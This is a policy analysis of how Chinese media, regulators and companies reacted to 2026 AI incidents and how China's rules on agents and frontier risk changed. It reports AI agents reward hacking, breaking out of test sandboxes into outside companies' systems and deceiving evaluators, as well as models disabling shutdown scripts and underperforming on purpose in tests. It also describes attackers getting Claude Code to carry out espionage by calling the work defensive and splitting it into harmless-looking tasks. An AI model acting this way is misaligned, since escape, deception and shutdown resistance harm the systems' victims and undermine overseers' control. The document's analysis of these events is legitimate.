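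Discussing GLM-5.2, Zhou said the biggest lesson for China's AI industry was that companies in fields such as security, finance and healthcare needed models they could run and control themselves, because they could not upload sensitive data just anywhere in an emergency. He said the lesson was not simply that Chinese models beat American ones. Hugging Face had made a similar recommendation.

Zhou also had a commercial interest in the warnings he gave. He predicted more escapes and autonomous attacks if the industry kept loosening safety limits while developing AI at high speed, and said that only companies with experience in both AI and cybersecurity would lead in making agents safe (ITBear's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI智能体逃逸* (2026)). His company, 360, has experience in both. He also said that businesses would need a dedicated security agent to monitor their other agents. That need may be real, but it would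 also give his industry a new product to sell.

Zhou had less to gain from his demand for stricter disclosure of AI incidents. He wanted official accounts to separate confirmed facts from speculation and from claims that still lack evidence, because anyone can now use AI to write a technical analysis that looks professional but is wrong. GLM-5.2, for example, was used to read logs, but within a week it was being described as a rescuer. Chinese specialists could also discuss the attack in such detail because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed information about it publicly. *AI Security Incident Case*, a technical study by NSFOCUS, another Chinese security company, draws on what the two companies published. TC260's 2025 emergency guide asks Chinese companies to report significant incidents to the regulator, but reporting to the regulator would not give outsiders an account of this kind.

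Academics had a smaller part in the coverage. Xinhua quoted Zhang Yue, a professor at Shandong University, who said the critical question for AI safety was whether people could adequately understand, verify and supervise increasingly autonomous systems. Zhang Yue also argued that open Chinese models would make the technology more diverse, which does not answer that question. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that the United States and China could work together on risk monitoring and security response. ChinaTalk's collection of reactions includes none from the Chinese scientists best known for warning about loss of control, such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. They may have spoken elsewhere, but the journalists seem to have treated the attack mainly as a cybersecurity story and contacted people who work in that field.

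This choice of experts affected the remedies proposed. Huang and Zhou explained how to restrict an agent that might misbehave, but said little about why the models had cheated or whether developers should train them differently. Science and Technology Daily did explain "reward hacking", in which a model reaches its goal in a way its testers did not expect. OpenAI concluded that it had to improve its models' alignment as well as its security. A company that followed only the security advice might build a better sandbox without making its model less likely to try to escape.

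### Did the later disclosures get their own response?

Anthropic disclosed similar cases on 30 July, and Meta and Google also reported that test models had entered real companies' systems. These disclosures do not appear to have drawn much separate response in China. Zhang Jiaxin's long article, published a month after Anthropic's announcement, does not mention it, though it notes that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations besides Hugging Face.

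Commentators who mentioned the later cases linked them to the July attack. HK01 cited Anthropic's disclosure and findings from Britain's AI Security Institute to argue that the attack was not a one-off. By October, Zhou was joking about the cases, saying in TMTPost's interview *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全* (2026) that a company would now be embarrassed to claim it had artificial general intelligence if its model had not gone out of control or done some hacking. He also called loss of control certain and unavoidable, and said the industry calls for the brakes while stepping on the accelerator.

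Zhou's joke echoes a suspicion that some Chinese writers already had about Mythos, that frightening disclosures are also advertisements. If many people come to see these reports as boasting, each new one will have less effect, even if the behaviour is getting worse. The response was also muted for simpler reasons, as Anthropic's cases were smaller and nobody used a Chinese model for help.

Yet the later cases should have mattered more to Chinese regulators than the details of any single attack. One escape could be the result of carelessness at OpenAI, but similar cases at several companies suggest that capable agents escape under ordinary testing conditions. Kimi K3's escape in Britain had already shown that Chinese developers should expect this too.

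## Why do Chinese outlets report the danger and blame the United States?

On 14 September 2026, TC260 warned in Framework 3.0 that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build their own successors. AI might then develop faster than people can foresee or control. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the same danger in an essay calling for slower development. Yet on the day TC260 released the framework, China Daily dismissed his proposal as self-serving, and the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering", as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports.

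A Chinese outlet can believe that AI is dangerous and still suspect the motives behind American proposals for dealing with it. Global Times attacked Amodei on 13 September but accepted that loss of control over AI was a problem for all humanity, according to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*. It objected to his motives and to what he wanted done about China.

### The "American disease"

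玉渊谭天's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument and says Anthropic has the "American disease". It was published on 30 August, two weeks before Amodei's essay. 玉渊谭天, known in English as Yuyuan Tantian, is a commentary channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, and ChinaTalk describes it as an authoritative voice for Beijing's views.

The essay appeared four days after the long reports on the Hugging Face attack but does not mention the attack. Its technical complaints are about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In July, MIIT had alleged that the tool sent users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. Yuyuan Tantian added complaints from developers, including one from a developer who found in January that Claude Code was contacting a website every few seconds. It also objected to an automatic mode, switched on by default since 14 August,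 in which the tool assesses which actions are safe enough to take without the user's approval.

The automatic mode raises a real question about AI safety. The opinions on agents that China issued in May give users the final say over what an agent does, and a tool that grants its own permissions weakens that control. But Yuyuan Tantian traced the problem to Amodei's character, arguing that a man who believes he is saving humanity will naturally want his AI to know more than its users and decide faster than they do.

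According to the essay, the United States let the problem grow. It says that Washington weakened a planned executive order on frontier models by cutting the government's pre-release access from 90 days to 30 and keeping it voluntary, and that investors excused the company's behaviour because they wanted returns. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 and gave $40 million to a group that campaigns on AI risk. Yuyuan Tantian concluded that Anthropic was buying the power to define which models are dangerous. It also thought Anthropic was in a hurry because Chinese models had nearly caught up and American cloud providers were negotiating to offer Kimi K3.

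An earlier version of this diagnosis appeared in October 2025, when the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng described the American pursuit of AI as a quest for divine enlightenment and contrasted it with China's practical interest in applications (Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, translated by Sinification).

The essay ends with two conditions for talks between the countries. The first is to separate real threats from commercial competition, using a scientific definition that both sides accept. Capabilities that could cause severe harm "can be jointly tested, jointly limited", but nobody should secretly interfere with ordinary research and business. The second is that American rules must bind American companies first. Washington should investigate them, publish how they identify and treat users from different regions, and let third parties audit this.

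The offer of joint limits is the most constructive part of the essay, but the distinction it draws would be hard to apply. Claude Mythos's skill at finding software flaws makes it both a commercial product and a possible weapon. Kimi K3 competes with American models on price, and has also escaped from a sandbox. Negotiators would have to name particular capabilities and agree on a test for each, but the essay specifies neither the capabilities nor the tests.

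Translators disagree about whether *anquan* means "security" or "safety" in the essay's passage on threats and competition. The English version published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, uses "security" (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026). ChinaTalk prefers "safety" because it reads the passage as a challenge to Western ideas about AI safety. It expects Beijing to put forward its own definition in the coming months and years. With "security", the passage sounds more like a familiar complaint about trade restrictions.

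### What Amodei asked for

Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that AI progress had sped up since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack also worried him, according to Radio France Internationale. In Lianhe Zaobao's summary, he called for outside evaluation of frontier companies, coordination among democracies, and global cooperation. He thought that without a slowdown, AI might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

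He also wanted to keep China behind, and asked for a ban on selling it advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights (the parameters of a trained model) from theft. He thought democracies should first widen their lead and then seek talks with China about slowing down together, on certain conditions. He compared such talks to Cold War arms limitation negotiations.

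If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China catches up, so Amodei wants restrictions on China that preserve the American lead while companies work on safety. From Beijing's perspective, however, the plan would have China accept restrictions now in return for possible talks later, when it would have less to bargain with. A Chinese official could therefore agree with everything Amodei says about self-improving AI and still reject his plan.

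### "Coordinated play" and "Cold War playbook"

Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. China Daily called the essay and the support for it from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman a "coordinated play", and suspected that the aims were to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies in Washington and keep investors excited. Tom's Hardware quotes these suspicions at length in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

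The papers described the restrictions accurately, but the claim that Amodei wanted to exclude China is only partly fair. He proposed negotiating with China, and his model was the Cold War arms talks, which bound both sides. The complaint does fit the middle part of his plan, in which democracies would coordinate first. Musk and Altman endorsed the essay within hours, but this doesn't show that the three men had planned a "coordinated play". Rivals who fear the same thing or want the same regulation could respond just as quickly.

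President Trump then rejected the call to slow down and described fears about AI safety as a "hoax". Despite this disagreement, Global Times quoted experts who said that both camps wanted to contain China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) had some evidence for this. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium because the United States might lose its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead. But if both calling for a slowdown and opposing one count as containment, Global Times could interpret almost anything an American says about AI risk as an attempt to contain China.

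Neither newspaper denied the danger. China Daily said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". In Global Times, Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) reported experts' view that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's risks. Four days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) acknowledged "legitimate safety concerns" but concluded that the executives mainly wanted to keep their market dominance. Guo called for safeguards against AI getting out of control the day after he complained of fearmongering.

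### When China is the accused

Chinese journalists could easily discuss the Hugging Face attack because an American company's agents had attacked another company based in the United States. They cover incidents differently when foreigners blame China.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in only a few cases. It said the attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive work for a security firm and had split the operation into tasks that looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. China's foreign ministry denied the accusation. Anthropic had not published the technical evidence that outsiders would need to check who was behind the attack,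 so the denial was hard to disprove.

Within weeks of the espionage report, Anthropic's head of national security testified to a US Senate subcommittee under the title *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Officials in Beijing therefore had reason to see the report as part of a campaign for tougher measures against China. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied to OpenAI's June 2026 report on influence operations.

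Neither report seems to have led to much discussion of AI risk within China. Diplomats answered both reports, and their job was to deal with the accusation. A government that denies an attack can't easily use it as an example for its own companies, although the method Anthropic described would work on Chinese models too. In the same month as the espionage report, CAICT published its tests of whether Chinese coding models help with attacks, but with 15 models to test, it must have started before the report came out.

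Chinese outlets also answered claims about influence operations with counterclaims. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, published on the Party newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, pointed to an American group that had paid influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to warn of Chinese AI. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, told Semafor that Chinese state media tend to "take advantage of narratives that are already underway in the US" (Capelouto 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*). She was talking about the backlash against data centres, but the same is true of AI safety, where American companies and their critics supply most of the material.

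Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 started a discussion in China, mostly about Anthropic. The company accused seven Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Arab News' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* says the report also described surveillance of Tibetans, Falun Gong followers and Hong Kong democrats. China's foreign ministry called the report a smear.

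Anthropic made one allegation that should have worried Beijing. It said that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, some with sensitive information, and that one item apparently concerned surveillance data linked to the Chinese military. If this is true, a Chinese company sent its customers' secrets to an American one, which is the kind of leak Chen Yixin warned about. But 聯合新聞網's *央視「玉淵譚天」反擊 指用Anthropic等於把數據交給美國* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian concluded that using Anthropic means handing data to the United States. *Anthropic之恶* ("Anthropic's evil"), from the commercial outlet 钛媒体, says that the company's "AI safety" looks more and more like a business.

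Chinese media have also left out or explained away problems with Chinese models. In January 2026, state outlets covered a *Nature* study that found that training a model on a small set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* found that the outlets implied only Western models had been tested, although one of the two models tested was Alibaba's Qwen. After Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox, Global Times' *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (2026) mentioned the escape as an example of stories that foreign media link to security and ideology. It also quoted researchers who called published security tests of Chinese models a typical way to scare off customers.

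Global Times had some basis for its suspicion. It cited an Axios report in which a source described a push to highlight security problems in Chinese models instead of banning the models. But a warning that helps a competitor can still be correct. Readers who treat every foreign test of a Chinese model as propaganda will miss the results that matter most for China.

### Distrust, bargaining and patriotism that sells

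The simplest explanation for why Chinese outlets report the danger and blame the United States is sincere distrust, and the evidence for it is strong. American chip controls restrict what Chinese laboratories can build, no Chinese company was allowed into Project Glasswing, and in June the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Anthropic had supported chip controls long before it called for a slowdown. On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, it published a paper urging the US government to keep China from catching up (Sherwood News, *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Liang and Hu criticised the paper in Science and Technology Daily (*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, 2026). The same newspaper later covered the Hugging Face attack quite neutrally.

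People with no official role share the distrust. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Most of the replies supported him. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* adds that political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and polls to explain what American AI leaders do, and often miss how strongly those leaders believe what they say. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), for example, points out that Anthropic called for a pause in June only days after reportedly filing for a share listing at a valuation near $1 trillion.

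The timing proves little, though it looks convenient. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports that Anthropic also warned investors about "existential" dangers in its prospectus. That warning doesn't prove Anthropic is sincere either, because companies have legal reasons to disclose risks.

Bargaining before the September summit probably explains some of the timing. Yuyuan Tantian's essay, which ended with terms for negotiation, appeared less than four weeks before the leaders met. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) had taken a similar approach on 27 July, accusing Washington of "AI hegemonism" over threatened sanctions and asking for more dialogue on AI in the same statement. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that on 9 September China again rejected American claims about distillation.

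The tone had not softened by late November, after the summit, as it should have if bargaining were the main reason. That month, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* responded to a New York Times article predicting that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its companies. Global Times wrote that Americans were the ones panicking and that China already had robust safety measures. Governments keep bargaining between summits, so one editorial cannot rule out bargaining as the main reason. But the attacks on Anthropic in May also came too early to be preparation for September alone.

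Commercial nationalism helps explain why there was so much of this commentary, since patriotic stories attract readers, as ChinaTalk noted of the GLM-5.2 coverage. On 19 November, the day of Anthropic's share listing, HK01's *起底Anthropic（一）* began a six-part exposé that called the company an ideological monster and compared it to a cult. The series is useful as evidence of what attracts readers, but is a less reliable source on Anthropic itself. Even its writer complained that popular Chinese-language accounts admire the company, so readers are less united than the headlines suggest.

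Some of the popular jokes about American AI can also be read as jokes about China. The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US' AI boom* (2026) describes spoof propaganda about a "Great AI Bubble" and comparisons with Mao's Great Leap Forward. The target is Trump, but Chinese readers know that the slogans come from their own country's past. Readers' tastes can't explain the statements of the foreign and commerce ministries, though. Distrust and bargaining are more convincing explanations for those.

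### What the commentary says about policy

State commentary is more useful for predicting which international deals China will refuse than how it will regulate AI at home. Yuyuan Tantian's conditions suggest that Beijing would resist any deal that lets American companies define which models are dangerous, or that ties safety rules to tighter chip controls. The conditions don't show whether CAC will require tougher tests of Chinese models. TC260 adopted much of Amodei's diagnosis on the same day that China Daily attacked his proposal, and someone who read only the editorial would have expected a different framework.

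In a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". His organisation works to bring the two sides together, so he has some reason to stress the agreement, but the framework supports his claim. A recent DeepSeek paper, which the company's founder co-wrote, also warns that agents can be "untrustworthy".

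Different priorities can still lead to different policies. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies talk about, and said developers might need to speed up to experience them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority before it acts, as happened with climate policy. Commentary that presents the danger as an American problem may delay that change, because it gives readers little reason to ask whether Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's agents could pose the same danger.

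## Which Chinese rules changed in 2026, and do they mention the incidents?

Chinese regulators were finishing several documents on AI risk while state newspapers were attacking American calls for a slowdown. Some of the documents come close to describing the foreign incidents, and others create legal duties for companies, but so far none clearly does both.

The most important rule change for frontier AI is TC260's Framework 3.0 of 14 September. TC260 wrote it under CAC's guidance, and CAC's data and technology centre took part, according to Xinhua. Its position on misbehaving models is therefore probably close to CAC's.

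### Three cases in a box

TC260's list of model risks includes "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). To finish a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In a box under this entry, TC260 cites industry reports of three cases but names no company or model, so any match with a known event is an inference:

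- The models that disabled their shutdown script closely resemble OpenAI's o3 in Palisade Research's tests.
- The models that performed worse on purpose in tests, or concealed what they had done, match laboratory results from 2025. The July attack partly fits too, since a United Nations scientific panel later found that OpenAI's agents had deceived evaluators and tried to cover up their cheating, according to a report on Sina News.
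- The models that entered real outside systems to improve their test scores had used flaws in the test environment or its configuration. This fits OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.

The third match is the strongest, because no comparable case appears to have been public before July. The word "configuration" suggests that TC260 also had Anthropic's cases in mind, because Anthropic's models could reach the internet through a setup mistake, while OpenAI's agents had to find their own way out. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, groups both companies with Meta and China's Moonshot. TC260 named no companies, which avoided embarrassing a Chinese developer as well as the American ones.

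The third example may also be a late addition. It begins with "in addition", and the entry above the box mentions taking outside resources but not breaking into somebody else's computers. TC260 ends the box by warning that such behaviour may leave people unable to control or interrupt a model and may invalidate safety tests. These problems follow from the shutdown and deception examples, but TC260 does not mention the victim of a break-in. OpenAI admitted its role 55 days before the framework came out, which left enough time to add a sentence. None of this is proof, and "in addition" is also a normal way to start the last item on a list.

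### Attacks that nobody ordered

TC260 returned to the subject of the box in its chapter on how people use AI. In the entry on agents that start an attack on their own, it says that severe cases could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

The box under this entry describes advanced models that have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated cyberattacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. The simulated attacks are most likely runs of the 32-step test at Britain's AI Security Institute, which Claude Mythos and then GPT-5.5 completed in the spring. The rest of the description fits Mythos' escape from its sandbox in April and Kimi K3's in August. Chinese journalists had paid little attention to the escapes that came to light after the Hugging Face attack, but TC260 treated them as a pattern by writing "repeatedly".

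TC260 blames such attacks on weak limits on a model's behaviour, weak sandbox isolation and weak real-time monitoring. The developer is responsible for all three, whichever country it is in. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, had given a different diagnosis a day earlier, when he wrote about states and groups using American models as weapons.

Two other entries fit Chinese complaints about the same events. TC260 criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models because developers design them alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, users cannot adjust them and they are bad at judging context. Hugging Face ran into the problem with context when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs. In the entry on cyber defence, TC260 also warns that uneven AI development is upsetting the balance of security capabilities. Chinese analysts had said something similar about Project Glasswing.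 These complaints are common in China, so TC260 could have written either passage without the incidents.

### What came from Xi's speech

In Principle 1.5 of the framework, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", TC260 singles out loss of control over agents' behaviour as a prominent risk and asks that AI always remain under human control. Most of this wording has sources other than the July attack, though the principle could easily be mistaken for another response to it.

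Xi Jinping used the phrase about human control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, according to The Straits Times. The principle's call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeats what he told the Politburo in April 2025. In May, a CAC official spoke of loss of control over behaviour when explaining the opinions on agents.

Xi's Shanghai speech was probably too early to be a response to OpenAI's disclosure. Concordia AI wrote about his attendance on 17 July, and OpenAI did not admit its role until 21 July, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without identifying the model. If Xi spoke on or around 17 July, his speechwriters had about a day to react to that announcement, and leaders' speeches take longer than that to prepare.

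DigiChina considers Xi's explicit use of 失控 (loss of control) the new element in the speech. It notes that "controllable", an old term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi raised the subject before he could have known that an American laboratory had lost control of its agents, though earlier incidents, such as Mythos' sandbox escape in April, may have played a part.

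TC260 also seems to have influenced Xi. He told the authorities to watch AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, categories TC260 had used since 2025. The preface to Framework 3.0 in turn includes a promise to look for the right answers to four "questions of the times" about AI. This is probably a reference to Xi's speech, where he asked early on how people should get along with thinking machines.

The speech can explain principle 1.5, but it can't explain a sentence about models that break out of a test to improve their scores. That sentence is closer to a warning from CAC.

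### The warning of 1 September

On 1 September, CAC's Wang Lihong warned about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack production systems, the computers an organisation depends on for its daily work. The warning came six days after OpenAI and the independent investigators published their long reports, and thirteen days before TC260 released the framework. CAC supervises TC260, so the sentence in the box reflects a concern the regulator had already expressed in public.

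The headline of Concordia AI's 10 September newsletter mentioned CAC's warnings about loss of control and risks from combining AI and biology. No 2026 foreign incident covered in the Chinese press involved both an AI system and a pathogen, so CAC was apparently looking at frontier risks more broadly and could use the July attack as a good example of one of them.

The Ministry of State Security was more explicit than TC260 or Wang. In a public warning translated by Sinocism, it wrote that one of OpenAI's large models "went rogue and escaped" during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face. It told readers that their phones and computers could be the next target, and that mainstream American models had been unable to handle the malicious code. Chinese agencies are therefore free to name the companies. TC260 may have left the names out because it was writing a technical reference that should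 last a year, or because Xi was about to meet Trump.

### What else is new since 2025

The preface's warning about AI that improves itself is new. The second edition described a sudden leap in intelligence only as a future possibility, whereas TC260 now writes that the acceleration has already begun to show. No accident abroad matches this passage, but experts had been discussing the subject in China, including at Concordia AI's safety forum during the Shanghai conference, whose speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan.

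TC260 also calls for active study of "consensus norms" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. It doesn't say who should agree on these norms or what they should cover, and in the same paragraph it calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. The general idea is older than the incidents. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by an American research institute, quotes a Chinese initiative of October 2023 that supported talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. A norm on catastrophic risk could become important in talks between governments, but for now TC260 asks only for research.

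The longest of the three appendices is new and covers how to manage the risks of agents. OhmyNews compares it to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, its operator cancels its credentials and removes any processes still running.

These measures suit a company that uses an agent in its office, and would have prevented many of the problems with OpenClaw. They would have been less effective against OpenAI's agents, which got into Hugging Face without permission by exploiting flaws. An approval step only works if the agent cannot get around it. But an agent with few permissions still starts with less access, and quickly cancelling stolen credentials limits what it can do with them.

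TC260 wrote little about the most surprising discovery of August, that hundreds of agents had organised themselves. The four agent risks in its main list concern permissions, planning, tools and memory. It discusses group behaviour that nobody designed under the heading of robots, with warehouses and drone fleets as examples. OhmyNews mentions a case study of a social platform used only by agents, so the drafters knew that agents communicate with each other. The investigators' reports came out only nineteen days before the framework, which was probably too late for TC260 to add a new category.

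TC260 went further on open-source models than it had in 2025. The second edition of its framework warned that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones, but proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread, which Carnegie Endowment found unsatisfying. TC260 now adds that people can remove or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that a developer cannot repair every copy after release. In a CCTV interview reposted as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says that the framework sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. The framework is guidance, so its prohibitions are not binding.

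Wen Yuheng, the law professor in that interview, attributed the new edition to advances in the technology. In the English version, published by China Daily, he says large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks on their own. He does not mention OpenAI or Hugging Face. His explanation accounts for the appendix on agents, which China would have needed anyway, but not for the details in the boxes.

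### Which of the documents bind anyone?

Wen calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. A company that ignores it breaks no law, but could find itself in a weaker position if something goes wrong. The other documents of 2026 vary more in legal force than in how much they owe to foreign incidents:

| Document | Date | Legal force | Trace of a foreign incident |
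|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics review measures | 2 April 2026 | Binding | None apparent |
| Rules on AI companions | Issued 10 April, in force 15 July 2026 | Binding | Weak: a provision on suicide, softened in the final text |
| Opinions on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | Guidance | Possible: a few details that fit OpenClaw |
| Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Guidance | Strong: unnamed cases that closely fit the July attack |
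| Mandatory standard for agents | In drafting by September 2026 | Binding once in force | Unknown |
| General AI law | Under research | None yet | None apparent |

The ethics review measures issued by MIIT and nine other institutions deserve more attention in discussions of frontier AI because, unlike CAC's rules on generative AI, they apply before there is a product. According to AI Safety in China, universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this condition.

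A committee could therefore in principle stop a Chinese laboratory from running a badly isolated hacking test, provided its members know what to ask. CAICT and another standards institute have announced supporting standards on risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills, and much of what the measures achieve will depend on these standards. The measures cannot be a response to Mythos, which Anthropic announced five days later, and the final text largely follows an even earlier draft.

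Existing law also covers some of the damage an agent might do. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, call the May opinions a policy document, but warn that a company whose agent deletes a customer's data or leaks personal information may already face penalties under data protection law, claims for damages or a duty to report the breach. A court or regulator could also decide that a company failed in its duty of care if it had no approval procedure or gave its agent overly broad permissions. Framework 3.0 might help the other side in such a dispute, because it lists precautions the company could have taken. But liability begins after somebody has been harmed, and a developer that expects to avoid harm may not spend much on isolation.

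By late October, China also had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI says do not mean the end of open-weight releases. The controls relate to the debate over Mythos and who may use the strongest models, since export controls determine who abroad can obtain a technology, not how carefully its developer must test it at home.

### The standard for agents

By September, China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard that would make some of this advice legally binding. It does not appear to have published a finished text by early December.

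TC260 was preparing standards for agents before the July attack, though the attack may have made the work more urgent. Its spring report on agents proposed eight standards and gave priority to six of them for the next one to two years. The six include security tests for agents, a classification of their uses, and rules for connecting agents to each other. Another covers the security of several agents working together, a problem that arose at Hugging Face a few months later. The report deals mainly with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, though it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

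Most Chinese standards are voluntary, so we cannot tell from TC260's proposals alone what the mandatory standard will contain. One document on agents, GB/Z 185-2026, already exists and covers their identities. The Z marks it as technical guidance, so companies do not have to comply with it.

For loss of control, the most important question is whether the mandatory standard will cover laboratory tests. A standard that covered only agents on the market would help people who use AI office assistants, but it would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which were not on the market when they attacked Hugging Face. The drafters also have to define "adequate isolation" so that an inspector can check it. They could require developers to cut off internet access during hacking tests, or to hire outsiders to try to break out of the sandbox beforehand. Companies could easily claim to comply with a rule that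 only required a secure environment, since every company whose models escaped in 2026 probably believed it had one.

CAC's rules on AI companions took effect less than seven months after the draft was published. A standard for agents will probably take longer, because the tests it needs are still immature.

### The general AI law

At a United Nations meeting in August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. The State Council had first announced an AI law in 2023, so his statement may not have been a reaction to the July attack. Sun was also addressing foreign governments, and his ministry will not write the law. "Research" is an early stage of Chinese lawmaking, before the legislature has an official draft to debate.

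In April scholars at Nanjing University became the third group to publish a draft AI law, after the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law. Their "basic law" is only 13 pages, less than half the length of the other two, and leaves the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for adding separate laws on risk, innovation and the state's use of AI.

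The Nanjing draft bans a few uses of AI, including terrorism, illegal mass surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Its high-risk category covers AI in areas such as infrastructure, courts, hiring and health care, as well as systems whose capacity for automated decisions or large-scale dissemination could create systemic risk. An agent still in testing that has exceptional hacking skills might count as a systemic risk, but the scholars do not list hacking skills. They published the draft two days after Anthropic announced Mythos, too soon to take it into account.

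Also in April, two articles in state media opposed such a law, arguing that the conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. China's actions since 2023 lend this view some support. Concordia AI observed of the revised Cybersecurity Law that the state prefers to add passages on AI to existing laws. Geopolitechs notes that CAC issued few hard rules after those on generative AI and kept its influence through the yearly framework.

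This approach is faster than legislation, since TC260 was able to describe the July attack within eight weeks. But a law could give inspectors access to a laboratory or let the government suspend a dangerous project, which a framework cannot do. No official draft law seems to have followed the experts' versions by early December.

### Nobody has been punished for an escape

No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have fined a developer, or refused to approve a model, because an AI system might escape its developer's control. CAC may raise such concerns privately when companies register their models. If it does, other developers do not learn what it found unacceptable.

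Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC data centre that helped write the framework, told CCTV three days after its release that compliance testing still needed work. He said China urgently needed regular professional tests to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of a model's guardrails. Wang did not mention sandboxes, though guardrail tests might eventually include attempts to get an agent out of one.

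In the same broadcast, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators inspect a sample. Such a system could catch a developer that exaggerates its precautions, but only if outside evaluators can enter the laboratory, and the framework gives them no legal right to enter.

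The rules in force in China gave CAC no obvious reason to act against Moonshot over Kimi K3's escape in August, which took place in a British test. The escape would otherwise have been an obvious first case, because the model was Chinese and a foreign government's institute had documented what happened.

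## Have Chinese AI developers changed how they test and release models?

At least one Chinese developer has changed how it releases models. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model had become so good at hacking. Moonshot had been less cautious with Kimi K3. It had scheduled the weights for release by 27 July, which was six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and anyone could download them by early August. No published Chinese rule required either company to wait.

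### What the companies had promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed AI Safety Commitments launched by an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect their data and infrastructure, allow outside oversight and research the safety of agents. Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had taken on AI safety.

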